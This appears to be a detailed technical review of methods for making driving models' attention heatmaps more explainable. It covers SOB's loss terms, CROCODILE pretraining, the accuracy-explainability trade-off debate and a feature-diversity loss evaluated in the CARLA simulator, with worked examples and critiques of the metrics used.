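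The model takes two consecutive 224 × 224 pixel frames, and a pretrained backbone turns them into C feature maps of height H and width W. An attention module called CBAM computes a mask of the same size, which weights both channels and locations. The model multiplies the feature maps by this mask, element by element, to get what Zhang and colleagues call the refined features. The last layers use these features to predict which of the three BDD-3AA actions are available, and the heatmap comes from the same features.

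The objectification branch is a segmentation network, meaning that it labels every pixel. It takes feature maps of several sizes from the backbone and predicts which pixels belong to vehicles, pedestrians, lanes, traffic lights and other driving-related objects. Its training signal is the Dice loss, which in its basic form compares the predicted object area Ô with the area O that people have labelled:

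L_O = 1 − 2|O ∩ Ô| ÷ (|O| + |Ô|)

If objects fill 17 of an image's 100 cells, and the branch marks 23 cells, 15 of them correctly, the Dice loss is 1 − 30 ÷ 40 = 0.25. A branch that marked nothing would classify 83 of the 100 cells correctly, but its Dice loss would be 1, the worst possible value. This makes the loss suitable for images that are mostly background.

The branch can affect the driving action and the heatmap only by changing the backbone that all three share, since its output feeds into neither. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) describes a more direct approach, which applies the extra loss term to the attention itself. The method prepares a mask of safety-critical regions for each camera image, based on assumptions about where a driver would look, and leaves out anything beyond a set distance. It then averages the attention weights in one layer of the network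 and penalises the difference between this average and the mask.

The simplification branch does act on the heatmap. It works in five steps:

1. Add up the C refined feature maps to get a single grid, and enlarge it to the size of the image.
2. Mark every pixel with a value of at least 0.5 as important.
3. For each labelled object, calculate the intersection over union between the whole important area and the object's bounding box. This is the object's importance, I.
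4. Rank the objects by importance and keep the top 70%.
5. Calculate the standard deviation σ of the importance scores that remain, and put a minus sign in front: L_S = −σ(I₁, …, I_M).

Training minimises the loss, so the minus sign means that training pushes the scores apart. Zhang and colleagues reason that the objects in a simple heatmap form two groups, important and unimportant. If the spread within each group stays about the same, increasing the total spread must widen the gap between the groups. They drop the bottom 30% because far fewer than half of the objects matter in most street scenes. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1, however, is largest when half are 0 and half are 1.

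The complete loss function is

L = 1 × L_A + 1 × L_O + 0.02 × L_S

where L_A, the driving term, is the binary cross-entropy, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the right answer about each action.

### The simplification loss for five objects

Suppose an image divided into 100 cells contains five objects, including a pedestrian and an oncoming car, and none of the objects' boxes overlap. Heatmap A marks all five objects completely and three cells of road, for a total of 20 cells. Heatmap B marks the pedestrian and one cell of the car, for a total of 7.

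| Object | Size in cells | Importance in heatmap A | Importance in heatmap B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 6 | 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30 | 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86 |
| Oncoming car | 4 | 4 ÷ 20 = 0.20 | 1 ÷ 10 = 0.10 |
| Parked car | 4 | 4 ÷ 20 = 0.20 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 2 | 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10 | 0 |
| Traffic light | 1 | 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 | 0 |

Seventy percent of five is 3.5, and rounding up keeps four objects. For heatmap A, the four scores have a mean of 0.20, so σ = √((0.10² + 0² + 0² + 0.10²) ÷ 4) = 0.07 and the simplification loss is −0.07. The same calculation gives −0.36 for heatmap B. Training minimises the loss, so it favours B. Zhang and colleagues evaluate finished models by their simplification degree, which is 100 times the standard deviation of all the objects' scores. It is 8.7 for A and 33.5 for B.

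Heatmap A shows a weakness in how the method defines importance. It marks all five objects completely, yet the pedestrian's score is six times the traffic light's, only because the pedestrian takes up more of the image. Size also distorted the grey-patch explanations. Small objects are harder to mark precisely, too. The last layer of a ResNet-18 divides a 224 × 224 image into a grid of only 7 × 7, so a bright spot will usually spill over the edges of a distant traffic light. Zhang and colleagues recognise that red lights are hard for driving models because they are small. They show a scene in which SOB predicts the actions correctly and its heatmap highlights the red light, but one scene isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

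The definition also limits the scores in a way that conflicts with the stated goal. Each object is compared with the whole important area, so if the boxes don't overlap, the scores can't add up to more than 1. A heatmap that marks exactly two objects of equal size gives each of them 0.5. With four objects in the calculation, marking one of them perfectly gives a standard deviation of 0.43, and marking two perfectly gives 0.25. The loss therefore favours a single highlighted object, even in a scene where two matter equally. A perfect outline of the parked car would also score as well as one of the pedestrian, so only the driving term trains the network to favour the pedestrian.

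The threshold in step 2 would be a problem for anyone repeating the experiment. A slight change in a pixel's value almost never moves it across 0.5, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and L_S, as written, could not train the network. Zhang and colleagues chose the standard deviation partly because it is differentiable, but they don't explain how they compute a usable gradient through the threshold. They presumably used a smooth approximation.

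### Ratings and the deceptive level

The main comparison covers four models with the same ResNet-18 backbone. Vanilla has no additions, RB adds the attention module, ROB adds the objectification branch to RB, and SOB adds the simplification loss to ROB. Five licensed drivers took the group's two tests of persuasibility, one with partial images and one with ratings. For correct predictions, SOB's explanations did best on both tests. SOB also had the lowest deceptive level, the average rating for wrong predictions divided by the average for correct ones.

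A deceptive level of 1 means that people find the heatmaps equally convincing whether the model is right or wrong, so the heatmaps don't help them spot errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher levels of the other three models to heatmaps that highlight too many objects.

The ratio can improve without people becoming harder to mislead. Suppose one model's heatmaps get an average rating of 3.0 when it is right and 2.4 when it is wrong, for a deceptive level of 0.80. A second model gets 4.0 and 2.8, for a level of 0.70. The second looks less deceptive, although people found its errors more convincing. SOB had the highest ratings for right predictions, which lowers its ratio regardless of how people rated its wrong ones. For safety, the ratings for wrong predictions should also be compared separately.

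The participants did not know what the models had predicted, so they could not mark down a heatmap just because the prediction was wrong. But this also meant that they judged only whether the heatmap looked like a sensible way to view the scene, and could not be deceived about an actual decision. A more direct test would show people predictions with and without the heatmap, ask whether each prediction is right, and count how many errors they catch in each condition. The models also make mistakes in different scenes, which may account for part of any difference in the deceptive level. Comparing the models only on scenes that all of them get wrong would remove that problem, though a dataset of 500 clips might contain few such scenes.

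### What each branch contributed

Zhang and colleagues trained two more models to separate the effects of the branches. OB has the objectification branch but no attention module, and SB has the attention module and the simplification loss but no objectification branch. They compared all six models by objectification degree (the share of the heatmap's importance that falls on objects) and simplification degree.

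| What was added | Models compared | Objectification degree | Simplification degree | Source of the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectification branch | Vanilla → OB | No rise | No rise | Grad-CAM for both |
| Objectification branch | SB → SOB | Rose | Rose | Attention for both |
| Attention and simplification loss | Vanilla → SB | Rose | Rose | Grad-CAM, then attention |
| Attention and simplification loss | OB → SOB | Rose | Rose | Grad-CAM, then attention |
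| Simplification loss alone | RB → SB | About the same | Rose | Attention for both |
| Simplification loss alone | ROB → SOB | About the same | Rose | Attention for both |

The first two rows show that the effects interact. Adding the objectification branch to the plain model did not improve its heatmaps, but adding it to a model that already had the simplification branch improved them on both measures. Zhang and colleagues speculate that the segmentation network finds objects mainly using the backbone's early layers, while the heatmap for OB shows only the last layer. They suggest that an attention module might then recover the object information for the heatmap.

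The same results could also come from an interaction between the objectification branch and the explanation method, with the architecture having little effect. Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps for every model without an attention module, while the heatmaps for every model with one came from its refined features. The objectification branch may therefore have changed OB's last layer in a way that a plain sum of the features would show but Grad-CAM doesn't.

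The same mixing affects the third and fourth rows, so they support the simplification branch less strongly than they appear to. In the last two rows, which share an explanation method, the simplification loss raises the simplification degree but barely changes the objectification degree. So SB's higher objectification degree compared with Vanilla must come mostly from the attention module or from the switch away from Grad-CAM, and the experiment doesn't show which. Researchers could separate the two without training new models by applying Grad-CAM to all six, since it works on any convolutional network. They could also add up the last feature maps of Vanilla and OB the way the simplification branch adds up the refined features, which would give all six models heatmaps of the second kind.

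Grad-CAM heatmaps are also narrower in scope than attention heatmaps, because each one explains a single chosen output, such as "steering left is available". An attention heatmap is the same for every action because the refined features feed all three outputs. If a van blocks the right lane and a solid line forbids moving left, one attention heatmap has to cover both decisions, while Grad-CAM can produce a separate heatmap for each.

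The group's next paper, *CROCODILE* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024), removes the mixing for one of the branches. The researchers gave every model an attention module and took every heatmap from the attention mask. They compared a model built on a larger backbone, ResNet-101, with and without the objectification branch. Five licensed drivers rated each heatmap, and the average was 2.48 without the branch and 2.70 with it. This is consistent with the second row of the table, but the gain is small, both averages are below the middle of the scale, and the researchers trained each of these models only once. They did not test the simplification loss again, and they used the 2023 design as their baseline instead of SOB.

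One training run per model is a weak basis for such comparisons, because equally accurate models can give divergent explanations of the same prediction. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) measures this "Rashomon effect" in models that predict actions in real driving scenes, by training whole sets of them and checking how far their explanations agree. Zhang and colleagues mention no repeated runs for SOB, so some of the differences among the six models could come from the random starting point of training. The effects that recur with different architectures are more convincing. When the researchers replaced CBAM with two other attention modules, ABN and CCNet, adding the SOB branches raised both degrees each time, and the heatmaps compared were attention heatmaps both with and without the branches.

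### Scoring a model on what it was trained for

The simplification loss is minus the standard deviation of importance over the top 70% of objects, and the simplification degree is the standard deviation over all objects. A model trained to minimise the first will almost certainly do well on the second. Its high score shows that the training worked, but not whether simple heatmaps are useful. SOB also has more objects with importance scores near 0 and fewer between 0.1 and 0.9 than Vanilla, which the loss rewards too.

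The objectification degree is less circular because it is measured on the heatmap, while the Dice loss applies to the output of the segmentation branch. A model can therefore do well on one and badly on the other. Adding the objectification branch to the plain model did not improve its objectification degree. Both quantities still depend on labels for the same kinds of objects, however, and Vanilla was trained without those labels.

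Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the standard deviation with the L1 norm, a more common way to make a network select few features. The original version scored better on both the objectification degree and the simplification degree. The objectification result is better evidence for the design, because only the original version was trained on a standard deviation, so it was expected to score better on simplification.

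The human ratings are the most independent evidence for SOB, because no loss term contains them, but they measure persuasibility rather than faithfulness. A heatmap summed from the refined features can already be bright where the later layers give it little weight, and training on the heatmap may make this more likely. Suppose one refined feature map has a value of 10 over a nearby car and the final layers give it a weight of 0, while another has a value of 0.2 along the kerb and a weight of 5. The sum is bright over the car and almost dark at the kerb, although the car contributes nothing to the decision and the kerb contributes 1. With the simplification loss, a bright feature map that the network doesn't use lowers the training loss without changing how the network drives. Little else in training would favour such a map.

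There is no sign that SOB does this, and a deletion test could check. If covering the one highlighted object changes the prediction much more than covering an equally large area elsewhere, the heatmap reflects the object's real influence on the prediction. Zhang and colleagues had such a test available. In their comparison of object-level and pixel-level explanations, published the same year, they warned that evaluations which leave out faithfulness may favour "manipulative explanations" designed only to satisfy people. That warning applies more strongly to SOB than to the methods they compared, because those methods explained finished networks and could not change them.

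*Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) lists the difference between training objectives and real-world goals as one reason driving models need explanations. When the explanation is part of the training objective, the same difference can arise within the explanation. The SOB paper nevertheless ends by recommending more of this approach. It proposes finding a measure of how acceptable a model's explanations are to people and training the model to do well on it, and the group hopes that its two degrees will eventually replace human experiments. Using the same measure to train the model and to replace human experiments would remove the only check that currently comes from outside the training process.

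### Accuracy

Simple heatmaps did not reduce accuracy in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained Vanilla, RB, ROB and SOB on five backbones (ResNet-18, DenseNet, MobileNet, Inception and ShuffleNet), and SOB was the most accurate on every one. If the four designs were equally good and the backbones independent, SOB would come first on all five about once in a thousand times. The backbones aren't fully independent, because they all learned from the same few hundred clips, but their agreement is still the strongest evidence in the paper that the branches help with prediction.

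With ResNet-18, SOB's F1 scores are 94.5% for accelerating, 62.5% for steering left and 65.2% for steering right, for a macro F1 of 74.1%. A model that ignores the image and always answers "available" scores about six points lower, and the whole difference comes from steering. SOB's F1 is no better than that model's on accelerating, which includes the scenes where a red light or a pedestrian should stop the car.

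The improvement over Vanilla may have little to do with explainability. Vanilla learns only from the driving labels of a few hundred clips, while ROB also receives a mask of all the objects and SOB receives the location of each one. Extra labels often help a network that has little data, regardless of their effect on its heatmaps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra labels may explain SOB's more persuasive heatmaps. The labels may also explain its accuracy. A fair control would be a model that learns from the same object labels through a task that doesn't shape the heatmap, such as counting the vehicles in the scene.

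RB, which has the attention module but no object labels, was more explainable than Vanilla but less accurate. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports a similar loss of accuracy on a different task. Adding visual attention to ChauffeurNet, a network that plans a path from a rendered overhead view, increased the distance between the planned and actual paths. The attention maps also highlighted every object that might be relevant, a fault that Zhang's group later found in ROB. *Attentional Bottleneck* addressed this with a narrower attention structure, which produced sparser maps that people could more easily match to particular objects.

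To look for a trade-off more systematically, Zhang and colleagues trained SOB with four different weights on the simplification loss and plotted accuracy against simplification degree, together with ROB, RB and Vanilla. They found no solid evidence that simpler heatmaps went with lower accuracy. Seven models are too few to rule out a small drop in accuracy, and a large drop was never likely at the chosen weight of 0.02. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so at that weight the simplification term can lower the total loss by at most 0.01. Raising the probability of one correct answer from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers that answer's cross-entropy by about as much, 0.011. The simplification term can therefore affect which of two networks has the lower loss when they drive about equally well, but it can't offset a noticeable loss of driving accuracy.

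Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability to the task, since a few objects usually determine which actions are available. They expect that in tasks where every object matters, Vanilla might be more accurate than SOB but less explainable, because it uses the whole scene. One such task would be choosing a speed at a crossing with three pedestrians, two cyclists and a turning lorry, where the simplification loss would still favour a heatmap with one bright object. The researchers left more complex tasks, such as predicting steering angles, for future work because it is difficult to have people evaluate the explanations.

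## Pretraining that raised explainability and lowered accuracy

The simplification loss is applied while a network learns to drive, so every training clip needs labels for both objects and actions. Later in 2024, Zhang and colleagues introduced CROCODILE, a method that addresses explainability earlier, during pretraining. A driving model's backbone is normally pretrained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CROCODILE adds a second round of pretraining on about 200,000 video frames from BDD-100K with labelled objects, then fine-tunes the whole model on BDD-3AA with driving labels alone. The driving task stays the same, so this case is mainly about what the backbone learns before it is trained to drive.

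### Two crops of the same car

The late layers of a backbone mix information from a wide area, so the features at a car's location also describe the road and the vehicles around it. CROCODILE trains the backbone to keep the car's features separate:

1. Choose the largest labelled object in the frame, for example a red car. Zhang and colleagues assume that this object matters most, because it is usually the closest.
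2. Cut the car out of the image, enlarge it to the size of the full image and pass it through one copy of the backbone. The resulting features contain nothing from the surroundings.
3. Pass the full image through a second copy, and cut out the part of its feature maps at the car's location. These features contain the car and whatever the network has mixed into it.
4. Move that box by 25% to 50% of its width and height, in a random direction, and cut out the features there as well.
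5. Average each of the three crops over all its positions, which gives three vectors with one number per channel: V̂ for the car on its own, V⁺ for the car within the scene and V⁻ for the shifted box.

The loss compares these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

L = 2 + S⁻ − S⁺

S⁺ and S⁻ are the similarities of V⁺ and V⁻ to V̂. If S⁺ is 0.80 and S⁻ is 0.70, the loss is 1.90. If training raises S⁺ to 0.95 and lowers S⁻ to 0.40, the loss drops to 1.45. Pulling matching pairs together and pushing others apart like this is called contrastive learning.

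Zhang and colleagues give the range of L as 0 to 2, but by their formula it is 0 to 4, since the similarities lie between −1 and 1. If the features are never negative, as at the end of a standard ResNet, the similarities can't be negative either, and L lies between 1 and 3. The error doesn't affect training, because adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradient. But someone who repeats the experiment could see the loss level off at 1 and wrongly conclude that training is only half finished.

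The gradient updates only the copy that receives the full image. After each step, the other copy's weights move 0.1% of the way towards those of the first, which keeps the target V̂ from changing abruptly. The driving model then uses the first copy.

The loss L only makes the features of the road point in a different direction from the car's. It doesn't make them smaller, because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so the later layers can still use them. This is a weaker effect than the paper's description of the method, which is that it suppresses irrelevant features so that the driving model will use only relevant ones. The shifted box still covers between 25% and 56% of the original one, so the backbone also has to separate places that are very close together. That alone could make heatmaps spill less over the edges of objects.

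### More importance on objects

Zhang and colleagues ran the extra pretraining for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), saved the backbone every 25 epochs and built a driving model on each of the eight saved versions. They repeated this for three backbones, ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201, using the attention module CBAM. They then compared CBAM with two other attention modules, CCNet and ABN, on ResNet-18 only. Most results are averages over five training runs. Every heatmap comes from an attention mask, so the explanation method stays the same throughout.

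The objectification degree rose as pretraining lengthened, staying between roughly 0.25 and 0.45. For all three backbones and all three attention designs, it ended up higher than with ImageNet pretraining alone or with the objectification branch. Adding that branch to a CROCODILE backbone raised the degree further for CBAM and CCNet but made little difference for ABN. In the example heatmaps Zhang and colleagues published alongside the paper, the highlighted area gradually shrinks towards a few objects.

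In the rating test with ResNet-101, CROCODILE's heatmaps averaged 3.44 out of 5, compared with 2.48 for the plain model and 2.70 for the model with the objectification branch. CROCODILE's gain of 0.96 is more than four times the branch's gain of 0.22, though it too rests on one training run per model. The researchers ran no deletion test, so the ratings and the objectification degree are both evidence about persuasibility.

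Pretraining on ordinary object detection produced a lower objectification degree than CROCODILE did. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-101 on BDD-100K as part of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, and then fine-tuned it for driving. They attribute the lower score to the detector learning to find all objects, when a driving model needs only the important ones. The heatmaps do highlight more objects, but the objectification degree counts every labelled object equally. A heatmap spread evenly over six parked cars scores as well as one confined to the car ahead, so the lower score must mean that more of the importance fell outside objects. The more relevant difference may be that CROCODILE is trained to distinguish a car's features from those of a slightly shifted box in a way that Faster R-CNN is not.

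The researchers also changed parts of the method one at a time, using ResNet-18 and CCNet. Each change lowered the objectification degree.

| Change to CROCODILE | What the heatmaps looked like |
|---|---|
| A random object instead of the largest | Still marked objects, with less focus on important ones |
| A random region instead of an object | No longer matched the driving scene |
| Slightly and heavily altered bounding boxes instead of the two crops | No longer matched the driving scene |
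| No shifted box in the loss | Still marked objects, with less focus on important ones |

The result in the last row occurs because, without the shifted box, a backbone can get a perfect score of S⁺ = 1 by outputting the same features for every image. With the shifted box, that backbone also gets S⁻ = 1, so its loss is 2 and ignoring the image gives no advantage.

The first row is harder to interpret. The largest object covers the most pixels, so a blurred bright spot centred on it is less likely to extend into the background than one centred on a distant pedestrian. Training on the largest object could therefore raise the objectification degree even when that object is irrelevant to the decision.

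### The fall in macro F1

Prediction accuracy, measured by macro F1, fell as pretraining lengthened, while explainability rose. The drop occurred with different backbones and attention designs, and Zhang and colleagues call this a typical trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

However, all the scores lie between about 0.65 and 0.72, and a model that always answered "available" would score 0.68 without using the image. The most accurate models are about four points better than this constant answer, and the least accurate are about three points worse. So as the heatmaps became more convincing, the models' accuracy fell towards the constant answer's score, and in some cases below it. A passenger who saw a heatmap centred on the car ahead would probably assume that the model was much more accurate than it is.

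A score below 0.68 doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing, because macro F1 depends heavily on how often the model answers "available". A program that always allows accelerating and allows each steering action in a random 80% of scenes has an expected F1 of about 0.95 for accelerating, 0.49 for steering left and 0.54 for steering right, for a macro F1 of 0.66. That is 0.02 lower than always answering "available", though neither method uses any information about the road. Some of the fall in the CROCODILE experiment could likewise come from models answering "available" less often for steering. To check, one could measure how often a model gives a higher probability to a scene where an action is available than to one where it isn't. This measure doesn't depend on the probability threshold for answering "available".

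Chance probably doesn't explain the whole decline in accuracy, since the decline recurs across designs and most data points are averages of five runs. But raising explainability doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. The extra pretraining may have replaced useful ImageNet features with ones that suit the new loss, and any long training on an unrelated goal could do that. If so, pretraining on random regions would also lower accuracy, while making the heatmaps worse. Zhang and colleagues report the objectification degree for that variant but not its macro F1, which would have been the most informative number for their claim.

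The choice of object may also have lowered accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' 2023 description of BDD-100K's tracking videos, movable objects are labeled continuously, while lanes and traffic lights are labeled in only one key frame per video. CROCODILE's largest object would then nearly always be a vehicle, and a lane line beside it would count as surroundings. Yet a solid line or a red light often makes an action unavailable. If this caused the decline, a better choice of objects would fix it without sacrificing explainability.

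The group has changed its conclusion about this dataset twice. In 2023, it found a trade-off between explainability and accuracy when it compared image networks with simple models that received lists of objects. In the SOB paper, Zhang and colleagues found no solid evidence of a trade-off, and their ResNet-18 model reached a macro F1 of 74.1%, higher than any model in the CROCODILE experiment. The training set-ups may differ in ways that affect the comparison, but the task was the same each time, so it can't have forced accuracy down in CROCODILE.

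### What an explanation term must cost

For methods that add a term to the loss, as SOB does, a short proof settles part of the question. Let A(θ) be the driving loss on the training data for a network with weights θ, and let E(θ) be the explanation term, where lower is better. Training minimises A(θ) + wE(θ), where w is the importance given to explanations. Take two values of w, u and v, with 0 ≤ u < v, and call the best networks for them θᵤ and θᵥ. Each is at least as good as the other at its own value of w:

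A(θᵤ) + uE(θᵤ) ≤ A(θᵥ) + uE(θᵥ)

A(θᵥ) + vE(θᵥ) ≤ A(θᵤ) + vE(θᵤ)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the driving losses gives (v − u)(E(θᵥ) − E(θᵤ)) ≤ 0, so E(θᵥ) ≤ E(θᵤ). The first line then gives A(θᵤ) ≤ A(θᵥ). The best achievable training loss on driving therefore can't fall as w grows.

Nothing in the proof concerns new scenes. Suppose that training can choose among only three networks, which rely on different things:

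| What the network relies on | Driving loss in training | Explanation term | Driving loss on new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings memorised from the training clips | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Vehicles, lanes and traffic lights | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| The nearest vehicle only | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

With w = 0, training selects the network that has memorised buildings. With w = 0.2, the three networks' totals are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.42, so training selects the one that uses vehicles, lanes and lights. With w = 0.5, the totals are 0.60, 0.47 and 0.45, so it selects the one that uses only the nearest vehicle. The selected network's training loss rises from 0.30 to 0.32 to 0.40, as the proof requires. Its loss on new scenes falls at w = 0.2, because the explanation term rules out the shortcut of memorising buildings, but rises at w = 0.5, because the term also rules out useful information from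 lanes, lights and other vehicles.

So an explanation term should help most when data is scarce and shortcuts are easy to memorise. In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, adding a loss on the attention maps let the models learn more from the same amount of data, and the benefit was clearest when data was scarce. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also trained with an interpretability loss and got better driving in simulation.

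The proof does not apply to CROCODILE, whose fine-tuning stage minimises only the driving loss and keeps the same architecture as before. The best achievable training loss is therefore unchanged. The extra pretraining changes only the starting point, so any resulting drop in accuracy must come from where 50 epochs of fine-tuning on a few hundred clips end.

### The chart and Rudin's reply

The belief in a general trade-off is older than these experiments. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US military's research agency, describes an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. According to the call, deep learning often predicts best and is hardest to explain, while decision trees are easy to explain but less accurate. A widely reproduced chart from the programme plots techniques on these two axes, with neural networks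 at one extreme and decision trees at the other.

The tension shown in the chart is plausible because a deep network can use any helpful pattern in the pixels, including patterns nobody has a name for, while a readable model is limited to what people can name. But DARPA did not regard the tension as fixed, and it wanted researchers to improve explainability while keeping performance high. Its list of design choices that might help included loss functions, training sequences and a network's initial conditions, which CROCODILE changes.

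Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the necessary trade-off a myth and uses the chart as an example. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, themselves call it a "notional graph". Rudin also asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, and points out that anyone can create a trade-off by removing parts of a complex model. Zhang's 2023 comparison is open to a similar objection because it compared pretrained image networks with much smaller models that were not given the images.

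Rudin's positive evidence comes mostly from data with meaningful columns. COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 factors, but three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest about as well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from reading the models and correcting the faults they revealed in the data. In such cases explainability improves accuracy, because people can act on what they learn.

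Driving models have faults of this kind too. Zablocki describes a classifier whose "can turn right" prediction depended on obstacles on both sides of the road. None of the 20 people in a control group noticed, but 65% of a second group of 20 did when they saw images altered just enough to change the model's output. A developer who learns of such a fault can collect data that breaks the false connection and retrain the model. An experiment with one fixed dataset and one round of training can't measure that benefit.

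Readable models are harder to define for images. Rudin's main example for images is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical sparrow. The network chooses a class using a weighted sum of these similarities, so the comparisons are part of the computation. Such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from, but harder to train.

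Rudin accepts that simplicity can reduce accuracy. One of the training objectives in the paper adds λ × size to the share of training examples that a model gets wrong. If λ is 0.01, the method gives up one percentage point of training accuracy for each rule it removes, the same trade-off as in the proof above. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) similarly finds no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but accepts that accuracy almost always falls when a model has to be extremely small. SOB's preference for a single highlighted object is closer to requiring an extremely small model.

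### Many models that are almost equally accurate

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best, to explain why an accurate model that people can understand should exist. With limited data, many models can be about equally accurate, so this set is often large, and a large and varied set probably contains at least one model that is easy to understand.

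BDD-3AA is small enough for the argument to apply. If a model predicts one action correctly in 70% of scenes, its measured accuracy on 100 test clips has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Many models that differ by several points would be impossible to rank on one such test set, so a developer could choose among them by explainability without a measurable loss of accuracy. The most pleasing explanation may not come from the model that has learned the right thing, so the developer would have to choose carefully.

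Rudin presents this as a reason to expect understandable models, not as proof that they exist, and warns that they may be hard to find. That warning matters more for driving than for court records, because searching through short lists of rules is difficult but possible, whereas nobody can search every possible setting of a ResNet's weights. A model with SOB's accuracy and CROCODILE's ratings may well exist, but gradient descent may never reach it.

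Direct tests of the trade-off have given mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research. Ensembles, which combine many models, were more accurate than readable decision trees and lists, but only by a limited margin. A second test, on real public-policy problems, showed no direct trade-off, and the readable types of model were not inherently easier to explain than the black boxes. This last result also undermines the chart, because it means a model's type doesn't fix its position on the explainability axis.

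Neither test involved driving. Kim and Canny trained steering networks with and without attention on three datasets totalling 16 hours of driving, and attention did not make the steering worse. Rudin would not count this as evidence that understandable models are accurate, because a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of Rudin's examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost identical. By that standard, all the driving networks in these comparisons are black boxes, with or without attention, SOB or CROCODILE. The experiments measure how much accuracy is lost by changing a black box's heatmaps, which may be far less than would be lost by making its whole computation readable.

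## A feature-diversity loss tested in simulated driving

Zhang's group tested its models on recorded scenes, where a wrong answer has no consequences. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what it sees next, so if the car drifts towards the kerb, the model has to drive on from there. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn used a closed-loop test to study the effect of adding one loss term, which makes a network's feature maps respond to different parts of the image. They report that both explainability and driving improved.

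Mirzaie and Rosenhahn added the feature-diversity loss to two existing models that learn by imitating an expert driver in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. TCP (Trajectory-guided Control Prediction) uses one front camera, the car's speed and navigation commands. One branch of the network plans a path, which a controller turns into steering, throttle and brake, while a second branch predicts these controls directly. The car uses a weighted mixture of the two sets of controls. They call TCP with the added loss DTCP. The second model, TransFuser, combines a front camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and only plans a path.

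### The diversity loss

The term comes from work on image classifiers. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, wanted a network that identifies each class, such as a bird species, from about five features, so that a person could follow the decision. With so few features, two that respond to the same red wing waste one of them. On one set of bird photographs, the diversity loss raised the accuracy of a five-feature classifier from 81.8% to 84.0%, but an ordinary classifier with 2,048 features stayed at 86.6%. (On aircraft, the ordinary classifier improved too, from 90.0% to 91.4%.)

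In the driving version, let mˡ(i, j) be the value of feature map l at position (i, j), and let f̄ₗ be that map's average value. Then:

ŝˡ(i, j) = [exp(mˡ(i, j)) ÷ sum of exp(mˡ) over all positions] × [f̄ₗ ÷ largest average of any map]

L_div = −(sum over all positions of the largest ŝˡ(i, j) among the maps)

The first bracket turns each map into shares that add up to 1. The second reduces the shares of maps that are weak overall, so the loss does little to push the network to locate a pattern that isn't in the image. The formula in *Take 5* has a third factor, the weight that the classifier gives each feature for the predicted class. The driving version omits this factor, so the loss no longer depends on how much a feature matters to the output.

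Suppose there are four positions and two feature maps, each with a value of 1.95 at one position and 0 at the others. Each map's shares are then 0.7 at its peak and 0.1 elsewhere. If both maps peak at the first position, the largest shares at the four positions are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the loss is −1.0. If the second map peaks at the second position, the largest shares are 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and the loss is −1.6. Training therefore favours separate peaks. It also favours narrow peaks, because two flat maps would have a loss of −1.0.

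The formula doesn't refer to objects. A map that peaks on a cloud lowers the loss as much as one that peaks on a cyclist, provided no other map peaks there. If there are at least as many maps as positions, the loss is lowest when every position in the image is the peak of some map. Only the driving terms favor peaks on the cyclist. The method has the advantage of needing no object labels, so extra labels can't account for better driving, as they might for SOB.

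### Driving scores and infractions

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn trained TCP and DTCP on 185,000 frames from four simulated towns and tested them on the LAV routes, a benchmark in two other towns. The driving score is the percentage of a route the car completes, multiplied by an infraction penalty that starts at 1 and shrinks with every violation. The results are averages over five test runs.

| Model | Driving score | Route completion, % | Infraction penalty (1 is best) |
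|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 53.1 | 88.4 | 0.60 |
| DTCP | 61.9 | 98.4 | 0.63 |
| TransFuser | 19.7 | 48.1 | 0.56 |
| TransFuser with the diversity loss | 29.6 | 55.8 | 0.58 |

Most of TCP's improvement came from completing more of the routes. If its completion had risen to 98.4% with the penalty still at 0.60, its score would have risen to about 59, which accounts for two thirds of the gain. For TransFuser, the change in the penalty is smaller than the variation between runs.

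The researchers also submitted DTCP and their own reproduction of TCP to the CARLA Leaderboard 1.0, which uses 100 secret routes. DTCP scored 70.7 and the reproduction scored 58.6. Using only one camera, DTCP came fourth of 31 submissions and had the highest route completion of the top entries, 95.6%. Its infraction penalty of 0.75 was worse than those of four of the other five top entries.

| Events per kilometre | LAV routes, TCP → DTCP | Leaderboard, TCP → DTCP |
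|---|---|---|
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.09 → 0.07 | 0.11 → 0.14 |
| Collision with scenery | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.28 → 0.06 |
| Red light | 0.04 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
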